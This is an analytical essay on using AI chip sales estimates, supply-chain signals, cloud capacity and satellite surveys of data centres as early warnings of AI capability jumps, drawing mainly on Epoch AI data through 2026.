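# Aggregate data on AI chips and cloud capacity as an early warning of capability jumps

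## How computing capacity becomes AI capability

Companies train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic AI uses. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google and Amazon have their own, called TPUs and Trainium. The computing power these chips supply is called compute, which can mean either a rate (operations per second) or a total (operations used for a task). Some data on compute is public. Chip designers publish sales, cloud companies publish spending, research groups estimate how many chips exist, and a few governments run surveys.

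Aggregate data on AI chips and cloud capacity might serve as an early warning of capability jumps. A developer that wants a much more capable model usually needs more compute, and months pass between getting the chips and finishing the model, so someone who tracks chips might anticipate a rapid gain in capability. An obvious weakness of this approach is that AI also improves for reasons other than chips.

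The fullest case for watching compute is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to trace. Large clusters are detectable because they hold tens of thousands of chips and draw dozens of megawatts. Their capacity is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed. Owners can also exclude others from using the chips, and very few firms can make them. The paper's least intrusive proposal is to use public information about compute to estimate what developers can build now and might build in coming years. A more ambitious one is an international registry of the "flow and stock" of new chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it, and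 that a determined owner could hide one underground.

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that governments could better spot "sudden advances in AI capabilities" and respond faster if cloud companies had to check their customers and monitor large-scale use. This supports monitoring individual customers, but the case for tracking totals is weaker and needs its own evidence, because a national or global total doesn't separate a developer preparing an enormous training run from thousands of firms running chatbots.

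### From wafer to released model

The chain begins with fabrication. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, prints circuits onto silicon wafers. Packaging then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. The research institute Epoch AI assumes the wafer is complete about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging starts about eight weeks before. In another analysis, Epoch AI places fabrication roughly 16 weeks before shipment. The two estimates probably differ partly because the ten-week figure counts from the completed wafer.

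SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, traced the supply chain for Nvidia's H100. Once the chips are packaged and tested, Foxconn builds them into modules, and Wistron mounts eight modules on a board with switches and cooling. Nvidia ships the boards to server makers and records the revenue four to five months after production started. At that point no AI developer has used the chips, because the server maker still has to build the machine and, in many cases, help install it on another continent.

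Installing chips requires a building, cooling and electricity. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Installation can take weeks or a few months if the building and grid connection are ready. Building a new site can easily take more than a year, and chips that arrive before it is ready sit idle.

Companies must then decide how to use the chips. Much of the world's AI compute goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. The exact share is uncertain. Sastry and colleagues quote older estimates that inference took 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use, while Nvidia put the share at 80% to 90% and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90%. Developers also don't always make each training run bigger than the last. Earlier GPT models were roughly a hundred times larger than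 the versions before them, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations in its main training stage to continue that pattern, but it used less compute than its predecessor.

The compute that goes into a run is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

GPT-4's training run reportedly took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Assuming the chips averaged 35% of that speed, they would have performed about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. A count of all the chips a company owns gives the number of chips and their peak speed, but not how many of them worked on one model or for how long.

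Training has several stages, and Microsoft AI (2026) describes a typical sequence for its model MAI-Thinking-1. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text from web pages, books, code and papers. Mid-training shifts the mix towards science, mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning then has the model attempt tasks and rewards good results. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that outside estimates of how long the largest runs take are usually three or four months. This is thin evidence, but it fits the GPT-4 figure.

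Testing and release come last, often in stages. OpenAI gave some users a limited preview of GPT-5.6 before general availability on 9 July 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Before public release, the developer already has the capability and can use the model for its own research. A warning therefore needs to come before the model is finished.

| Step | Typical duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | About 2 months before packaging starts | Epoch AI |
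| Packaging, assembly and testing | About 2 months | Epoch AI |
| Shipment and server building | 1–2 months | Assumption |
| Installation and power | 1–3 months at a ready site, over a year at a new one | Assumption |
| Allocation to a run | Days to months | Assumption |
| Pretraining | 3–4 months | gw |
| Mid-training and reinforcement learning | 1–3 months | Assumption |
| Testing and staged release | 1 month to several | Assumption |

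The steps can overlap. A developer may start a training run in the first finished hall while electricians wire the second, or do reinforcement learning on one model while pretraining the next.

### Inventory, shipments, installed stock and cloud capacity

Chip figures are easy to misread, because a number can refer to any of several points along this chain.

Unsold inventory consists of finished or part-finished chips that makers and distributors still hold. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's balance sheet for January 2026 showed $21.4 billion of inventory: $8.8 billion of finished goods, $8.8 billion of work in process and $3.8 billion of raw materials. These figures are valued at production cost and cover every line of Nvidia's business. Inventory can be large for reasons unrelated to demand. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200 chips that were not being used for training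 and were probably meant for Chinese customers once exports won approval.

Shipments are the chips sold or delivered in a period. The installed stock is all the chips delivered so far that are still usable, so it rises with shipments and falls with retirements. Cloud capacity is narrower because it covers only the computing power that an operator has installed and can use or rent out. An accelerator in a crate beside an unfinished data centre counts toward the installed stock but not toward cloud capacity. Cloud capacity is often stated in megawatts or gigawatts, which measure computing power only indirectly, since a newer chip does more work with the same electricity.

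AI accelerators can be reused. The chip that trained one model in March can train another in July and serve customers in between. Oil is different because a refinery uses up each barrel, and traders can infer from a fall in inventories that consumption is outrunning supply. With accelerators, a capability gain need not follow a delivery. If a company owns a million accelerators and raises the share on its main training run from 10% to 40%, the run gets four times the compute per month without any change in shipment figures.

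### What more compute buys

Researchers can say fairly precisely what extra compute does to one quantity, the pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. As compute grows (with model size and data growing to match), loss tends to follow a power law, known as a scaling law:

L = L₀ + A × C^(−0.05)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, A is a constant, and L₀ is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is never perfectly predictable. The reducible loss is the part of L above L₀. The exponent −0.05 is illustrative. Doubling compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, a cut of about 3.4%. Increasing compute tenfold cuts it by about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

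Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model does, so those returns may matter more than they appear to. On OpenAI's measure, log-perplexity, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* associates the first figure with fluent conversation and the second with productive step-by-step reasoning, but acknowledges that nobody could predict which capabilities would appear at which loss. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. Sastry and colleagues note that performance on particular tasks can improve suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Some researchers attribute this to scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly right answer makes steady progress look sudden. Others reply that in practice a nearly right answer is often useless. On either view, loss can be predicted from chips much more reliably than capability can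 be predicted from loss, and an early warning requires both predictions.

Loss also leaves out much of modern training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, even though they came out almost three years apart.

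Better methods and data raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reports an Epoch estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss was falling about threefold a year. Heim and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled every six months, or grew fourfold a year, over the long run to 2024. If we ignore that the two rates come from different periods, together they imply that effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the natural one for power laws, physical compute accounts for 56% of that growth. The other 44% comes from the fall in compute needed, which even a perfect record of every training run's hardware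 would miss.

A warning system could handle a steady threefold gain in efficiency by building it into the trend. A sudden gain is harder to handle because a better training method applies at once to every chip its owner already has. The effect on capability is hard to estimate, but Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* roughly equates a tenfold rise in effective compute with one standard deviation among human exam-takers, with big error bars. A one-off tripling of efficiency would then add about half a standard deviation without appearing in chip data. Heim and colleagues accept that better algorithms weaken compute as an instrument, but argue that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as scaling keeps improving models. That seems right, and it helps a regulator decide whom to watch, but it is less useful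 for predicting when capability will jump.

### Testing a warning

A capability jump is a rise in measured capability that exceeds the preceding trend by a large margin, which has to be specified as a number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into one score. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be noise. The intervals for OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.1 in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro are well apart, and the gain between them averages about one point a month.

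One workable rule is to fit a straight line to the best ECI score over the previous two years and extend it by six months. A jump has occurred if the actual best score is above the line by more than the forecast's 95% margin of error. With a trend of one point a month and an illustrative margin of three points, the best score would have to rise by more than nine points in six months, rather than the expected six. The rule should also require a break in a second measure, because measures sometimes disagree. One option is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, it found none in a test of coding under tight limits, where a single straight trend fitted the results best.

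Accelerations are easier to identify in hindsight. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it. This method can detect a bend only once enough models have appeared after it, which is too late for an early warning.

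*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, states that "we lack real-time indicators that would provide early warning of rapid capability gains". Language models largely drafted the review, and researchers directed and checked it. It calls for dashboards "that go beyond raw compute and benchmark scores". It gives compute trends its highest rating for robustness, which covers the consistency and independence of the signal but not its predictive accuracy, and it cautions that compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability. Its highest priority for tracking is how much AI research AI systems already do themselves, for example their share of code changes and experiments. Developers hold those figures, but outsiders can at least try to count chips.

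A chip count is useful as a warning only if unusual growth stands out from the error in the count. If the installed stock normally grows 15% a quarter and grows 20% in one quarter, quarterly estimates with independent errors of 10% will not reliably show the difference. An error that stays the same percentage from quarter to quarter matters less, because it cancels out of the growth rate.

False alarms must also be rare, which is difficult to achieve when jumps themselves are rare. Even an indicator with seemingly good detection and false-alarm rates can be wrong most of the time it gives a warning. If two jumps occurred in 20 quarters, an indicator that flagged 80% of jumps and 15% of quiet quarters would give, on average, 1.6 correct warnings and 2.7 false ones.

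And the warning has to arrive in time. For a model trained on newly delivered chips:

lead time = delay from chip delivery to finished model − reporting lag

In an illustrative case, installation takes two months, pretraining three and the later stages two, so a model is finished seven months after its chips are delivered. If quarterly totals are published two months after the quarter ends, a chip delivered mid-quarter appears in the data after three and a half months, a month and a half for the quarter to close and two for publication. That leaves a lead time of three and a half months before the model is finished. If the data come from an annual survey published nine months after the year ends, the average lag is 15 months, and the figures appear eight months after the model is finished.

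Counting chips when they are packaged instead of when they are delivered would give about two months more warning, if packaging data were published as quickly as delivery data. But it is harder to tell at packaging who will get the chips or what they will use them for. When a developer retrains on accelerators it already owns, there is no delivery to report, so publishing shipment data faster would not help.

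## Estimating chip production and stocks from company accounts

No company publishes a running count of the accelerators it has sold, so outsiders must estimate the number from financial reports. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open dataset that breaks sales down by quarter, designer and chip model. Its figures begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. It is meant to count chips that have reached a buyer and are ready to install, even if they are not yet running, and it does not subtract retired chips. This omission makes little difference while sales grow so fast that most of the stock is new. Epoch AI thinks the designers missing from the dataset, such as Microsoft, Meta and Intel, together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

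### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

The evidence is best for Nvidia, which also matters most because its chips supply over 60% of the total. Each quarter, the company reports its data-centre revenue, split into compute and networking. In fiscal year 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025), compute revenue was $102.3 billion. The calculation below uses that revenue to estimate the number of chips. It simplifies Epoch AI's method, which works quarter by quarter and uses ranges instead of single values.

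A little of the revenue comes from software and cloud services. If hardware is 97% of the total, the middle of the assumed range, it brought in $99.2 billion. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish how this splits between chip models, but its executives tell investors a good deal about it. The H20, a weakened chip made for China to comply with American export rules, brought in about 13% of that, or $12.9 billion. Blackwell, a new generation of chips, brought in $11 billion in the last quarter of the year. That leaves $75.3 billion for the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation.

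Prices are harder to establish because large customers negotiate their own. Press and analyst reports suggest prices of $25,000 to $32,000 for a Hopper chip in 2024, $10,000 to $15,000 for an H20 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell. Dividing each chip's revenue by the geometric mean of its price range gives the number of units. Multiplying that number by the chip's peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100 gives H100-equivalents (H100e).

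| Chip | Revenue | Assumed price | Units | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell (B200) | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.03 million | | 3.58 million |

Epoch AI's own quarterly figures for calendar 2024, which runs a month earlier than the fiscal year, also add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s. The total in the table would fall to 3.1 million H100e if every price were at the top of its range, and rise to 4.0 million if every price were at the bottom.

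Revenue alone would have been a poor guide to computing power that year. The H20 accounted for 13% of hardware revenue but only 4% of H100e, while Blackwell accounted for 11% of revenue and 21% of H100e. When buyers move to a new generation, computing power can rise steeply while revenue rises modestly.

Prices are uncertain partly because some customers buy bare GPUs from Nvidia and others buy whole servers. One estimate is that an eight-GPU H100 server costs 38% more than the GPUs inside it. Blackwell chips are mostly sold in racks of 72, which analysts price at $2.6 million to $3.5 million, including networking that Nvidia books separately. Epoch AI got its Blackwell price range by widening a narrower one, an adjustment it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

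### Nvidia's own count

Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding sales to China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so his figure amounts to 3 million Blackwell chips. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

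The model overestimated the number of Hopper chips by about 8% and underestimated the number of Blackwell chips by 15%. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 6.84 million in the model against 7 million. The model's total for computing power is about 7% too low in H100 equivalents (H100e), because each Blackwell counts for about two and a half H100s.

That is a good result for an estimate from public accounts, but the Hopper comparison is not an independent test, because Epoch AI raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to account for Huang's figures. Huang also said that Hopper had earned $100 billion, which implies $25,000 a chip. At that price, the model's estimate of about $126 billion in Hopper revenue would mean 5 million chips, well above Huang's count. The Blackwell comparison is more informative. The model implies about 5 million pieces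 of silicon and Huang counted 6 million, a gap that rounding can't explain.

A 15% error would have little effect on a growth rate if it applied equally to every quarter, but this one arrived with a new chip generation. Epoch AI's January 2026 table shows Nvidia's quarterly sales in H100e doubling between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, as Blackwell took over. If we scale each generation to Huang's count, assuming its percentage error was the same in every quarter, sales rose about 2.5 times. The model therefore understated growth during the change of generation, when a warning system would most need an accurate figure.

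### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google reports no chip sales because it uses its TPUs itself or rents them out. It buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and places the orders with TSMC, so Epoch AI works from Broadcom's accounts. In fiscal 2024 Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors, and its executives said 65% to 70% of such revenue came from custom accelerators, which gives $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

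Analysts then have to estimate the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the chip's silicon, memory and packaging. At a margin of 50%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,000, and at 65% it sells for about $2,860. Both margins are plausible, so the choice between them can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%.

The mix of chip models matters even more. By Epoch AI's figures, Google got about three times as much peak computing power per dollar from its TPU v6e as from the v5p. The estimate of how many of each Google bought depends heavily on conversations with experts. When Epoch AI revised its estimates to assume an earlier switch to the v6e, the estimated computing power of all TPUs rose by 36%, although the estimated number of chips rose by only 5%.

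The estimate for Amazon was further off. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in two large data centres that Amazon had built for the AI developer Anthropic. It arrived at a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million, based on a guess that the two sites held about half of all Trainium2s. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was 1.8 times the true figure, which lay below the plausible range. Epoch AI now thinks the two sites held about a million chips at the end of 2025, nearer three quarters of the total than half. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, or just under 5% of the world total as it then stood.

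Amazon gives no quarterly figures, so Epoch AI spreads the company's disclosed total over time by assuming smooth growth of 11% to 22% a quarter. For Huawei, it combines analysts' annual estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. In Epoch AI's January 2026 table, sales of Huawei's 910C rise from 12,500 in the last quarter of 2024 to 150,000 in the next and stay there for the rest of 2025, because each quarterly figure is an annual estimate divided by four. A rule for flagging sudden rises would flag this one, and would miss a real surge at Amazon until the company disclosed another total.

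Quarterly estimates are imprecise even for chips with better evidence. Epoch AI says most of its 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The interval for Nvidia's B200 in early 2025 is narrower, at 444,000 to 609,000 chips.

### How the growth estimate changed

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put global AI compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents when the explorer launched. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the launch to 8 January 2026. Later Epoch AI documentation raised the total to about 20 million, with more than 10 million from chips sold in 2025.

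Epoch AI has since reported that the total computing power of all chips sold to date grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The January table adds up to about 12.6 million H100e by the end of June 2025, or a little over 12 million after the correction for Amazon. Together, these figures imply roughly 32 million H100e by mid-2026, though the calculation mixes two versions of the data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a further update to the dataset on 24 November 2026.

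The estimated growth rate has changed more than the estimated totals. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October it reported growth of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The two estimates are comparable because both are based on the computing power sold in each quarter, though the January one could be read as describing the total stock.

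They also conflict less than they seem to. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 gives an average annual factor of

(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

The match is partly luck, because the January fit also included 2022. But it suggests that the lower figure came mostly from treating 2023 separately, and that growth had not suddenly dropped during 2026.

The starting date of the fit strongly affects what looks like a break from trend. An observer who took 3.3 as the normal annual growth factor would expect quarterly sales a year later to be about a third higher than an observer who took 2.5 would, and might mistake ordinary growth for a slump. An older Epoch AI estimate, for Nvidia alone, had the total growing by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. The only obvious break in the series is the surge of 2023, which Epoch AI says came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and was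 led by the H100.

Individual designers' sales move more abruptly than the total. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Broadcom's TPU shipments had risen about 65% between the second and third quarters, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, because Google was also moving to a more powerful model. Growth of 2.5 times a year is about 26% a quarter, so a doubling is far above trend. But it is weak evidence of anything unusual, because Google tends to stop making one TPU before starting the next in its class, which makes its computing power rise in steps.

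### How old the figures are

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October, and it publishes results about a month later. Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November. Epoch AI converts both companies' sales figures to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter.

Converting fiscal quarters to calendar quarters delays the estimates. The January 2026 table marks the fourth quarter of 2025 as incomplete because its Nvidia data stop on 26 October and its Broadcom data on 2 November. Nvidia's accounts for the rest of the calendar quarter came out in late February.

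The method also smooths the data. About 70% of the fiscal quarter in which Nvidia earned its first $11 billion from Blackwell fell in 2024, so the method assigns about 70% of those chips to 2024. If Nvidia delivered most of them in January 2025, the estimate makes a sudden start look gradual and puts some of the chips in the wrong year.

The October 2026 growth estimate came out on October 29 and included Nvidia sales only through July. By the publication date, four and a half months had passed since mid-June, the middle of the last quarter it covered. If a model is finished seven months after its chips are delivered, as in the illustrative schedule in the previous section, the estimate gave about two and a half months of warning for chips sold in mid-June. Someone working directly from Nvidia's August results could have had two more months, but would have had to repeat the whole estimate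 alone.

This delay matters more when chip generations change. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, but had recognised no Rubin revenue by the end of July, so Rubin contributed nothing to the October estimate. That estimate showed some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests they may reflect a lull between generations. An observer could have seen sales growth weaken while much more powerful chips were beginning to ship.

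### Looking earlier in the supply chain

If sales figures arrive too late, we can look at earlier steps, such as the future sales that Nvidia's executives sometimes discuss. GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026* reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts on a call in late 2025 that Nvidia could already see half a trillion dollars of Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. Nvidia's data-centre division had earned $131.4 billion in the nine months to October 2025, or about $14.6 billion a month. Even if we subtract all of that, including revenue from older chips, $369 billion remained for the next 14 months, or about $26 billion a month.

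More than a year ahead, Nvidia was signalling that its monthly revenue would rise by about 80%. This is far earlier than any count of delivered chips. But the figure is in dollars and isn't split by customer, chip or month, and a large planned rise isn't necessarily a departure from trend. Converting it into computing power also requires prices that nobody outside the company knows yet.

Nvidia's quarterly filings include two further clues, inventories and purchase commitments. Inventory figures come out in the same reports as revenue, so they can add at most four or five months of warning, the time between the start of production and the recorded sale. The $8.8 billion of finished goods on the January 2026 balance sheet covers every Nvidia product, so it can't be converted directly into a number of chips. If all of it were B200s, which cost roughly $6,400 each to make, it would amount to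 about 1.4 million chips, or about 240,000 if a reader mistakenly divided by the selling price. A rise in inventories can mean either that Nvidia is preparing a big launch or that chips aren't selling.

Purchase commitments are promises to buy wafers, memory and packaging from suppliers. Nvidia often makes them before production begins, so they can give more notice than inventories. But some cover several years of supply, and they grow when components get more expensive, even if Nvidia orders no additional chips. In 2025, for example, buyers competing for memory drove up its price.

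TSMC publishes its revenue every month, about ten days after the month ends. A chip ships about ten weeks after its wafer is completed, so a wafer delivered in mid-month shows up in TSMC's figures about six weeks before the finished chip leaves the factory, and several months before the chip could appear in Epoch AI's dataset. No other regular series is as quick. But TSMC's figure is a single total for all its customers, including phone makers. If accelerators brought in a fifth of revenue (an illustrative share), a 25% jump in accelerator wafers would raise the total by only 5%, which a busy season for phones could easily hide.

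Packaging and memory are more specific to AI. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a dataset on how much the four big American chip designers use of the world's advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory packaged with the processor). The dataset counts these components in the quarter when manufacturers used them, rather than the later quarter when the chips were sold.

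Epoch AI calculates its component figures from its estimates of chip sales. A chip's memory therefore enters the data only after the chip is sold, so the figures do not give an earlier signal than sales do. The series also covers only early 2024 to the end of 2025. It can still be used to check the sales model for consistency. If the model implies more packaging than analysts think TSMC can supply, something in the model must be wrong.

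Independent data on packaging can give better estimates, and in one case did. In early 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. You, Somala and Edelman cited a Morgan Stanley range of 1.1 million to 1.4 million and judged that it now looked like an underestimate. After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI revised its figure for 2025 deliveries to about 1.1 million. The forecast was made nearly a year before the data-centre estimate and was much more accurate. This is one case, and the quarterly split of Amazon's total is rough, but it is the best evidence in this material that data from earlier in the supply chain can give both more warning and a more accurate estimate.

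The component to watch is the scarcest one. *VectorShift*'s summary of Nvidia's call for the quarter to October 2025 lists power, financing, memory and chip fabrication as constraints, and reports that cloud companies were sold out. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. While memory is the bottleneck, new packaging lines add few finished chips, so a jump in packaging capacity would be a false alarm. Memory output can also mislead, because designers keep putting more memory on each chip.

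### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The dataset's unit, the H100 equivalent (H100e), does not account for memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100e because their peak 8-bit speeds are the same. In the January 2026 table, Nvidia's B300 and B200 both count as 2.53 H100e, although the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory. The unit also leaves out the connections between chips, the software and any gain from calculating with 4-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's newsletter post *How Much Compute Does China Have?* acknowledges that memory and software are critical to a chip's performance, but uses H100e on the grounds that nothing better was available.

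In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index. It estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once when running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The technology site iXBT explains the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The calculation is for a model that has 262,000 tokens (fragments of text) already in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones for each request. A chip with too little memory can hold few such conversations at a time, however fast its arithmetic. On this measure, one GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks, is equivalent to eight H200s. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak computing power in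 mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity for running agents. The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold growth figure is 4.2 to 5.1, so uncertainty about chip sales cannot explain the gap between 4.6 and 2.6.

The index is still calculated from specifications. When Epoch AI checked it against an actual model, Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. By contrast, Nvidia reports that in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an H200 system. A B300 has twice the rated power of an H200, so the advantage per chip could be as much as 40 times. This is a vendor's account of a favourable case, but it means the ratio between the two chips can be 2.5, 8 or several times 8, depending on the workload.

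Whether AI computing capacity grew unusually fast in the year to mid-2026 depends on the unit. In H100 equivalents (H100e), it grew 2.6 times, close to the recent trend of about 2.5. Capacity for running agents grew far faster, in large part because of a one-time change from Hopper to Blackwell chips. The step from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied this capacity per chip by eight, and Epoch AI expects the next step, from the GB300 to Rubin, to multiply it by about 2.2.

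Peak arithmetic matters more for pretraining, which keeps a chip's processors busy on large batches of text. But in reinforcement learning, the model's repeated attempts at tasks are inference. A developer that replaced H200s with GB300s could therefore gain much more capacity for reinforcement learning than its H100e total indicates. The index that would have shown this gain came out in November 2026, more than four months after the end of the year it measured.

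## Measuring cloud capacity and who uses it

It is hard to tell from estimates of chip sales when the chips start running or which developer runs them. To find out, outsiders look at data centres and at what cloud companies disclose about their spending and customers.

### From satellite image to H100e

The most detailed public dataset on AI data centres comes from Epoch AI and covers 99 sites. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers learn of sites from news, permits or satellite images. They then distinguish a data centre from a warehouse by its cooling units with fans, rows of diesel backup generators, and grid substation. Diesel generators pollute, so operators normally need an air-quality permit for them. Permit applications often include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

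Cooling equipment is the main clue to size. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the capacity of the cooling units indicates how much power the computers can draw:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Total facility power, which includes cooling and lighting, is usually 20% to 50% higher.

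At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, within 1% of the capacity in a permit. The model is usually less accurate. Its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, some of which had already been used to tune the model. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It once mistook the type of cooling on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

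The site at Abilene, Texas, shows how the rest of the calculation works. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them, as part of a building programme called Stargate. Crusoe, the company that built the site, reported 103 megawatts of IT power for each of the eight buildings. A Blackwell GPU, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e, so one building should hold about

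103,000,000 W ÷ 2,090 W ≈ 49,300 chips

49,300 × 2.53 ≈ 125,000 H100e

The estimate from power alone very closely matches Crusoe's disclosure, which also said that each building would hold 50,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000 H100e per building and 1.02 million for the site. If outsiders had known the power only to within a factor of 1.4, their estimate could have been anywhere from 91,000 to 178,000 H100e per building.

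Establishing when the buildings opened was harder. Contractors began clearing land for the first two in May 2024, and the first was fully running in September 2025, so anyone watching by satellite had about 16 months' notice. By March 2026 the third and fourth buildings looked finished from outside. In mid-April Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that all four were operating. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which is the capacity of only two buildings. The estimate had been twice the true figure, and Epoch AI moved its estimated opening date for the other two to late May.

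In the autumn the dataset lagged behind deliveries. On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the dataset still listed four buildings until 28 October, when the site's listed capacity rose from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e. On 1 November it rose again to 1,019,000. The dataset therefore showed OpenAI's largest site doubling in four days, though Oracle had delivered two of the four added buildings at least seven weeks before the second increase.

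Epoch AI's opening date for the last two buildings is an extrapolation. In March, Building 8 looked roughly like Building 3 had in September, so Epoch AI assumed it would open seven months later, based on its original dates for Building 3. By Epoch AI's revised dates, Building 3 took eight months, which would put Building 8's opening in late November.

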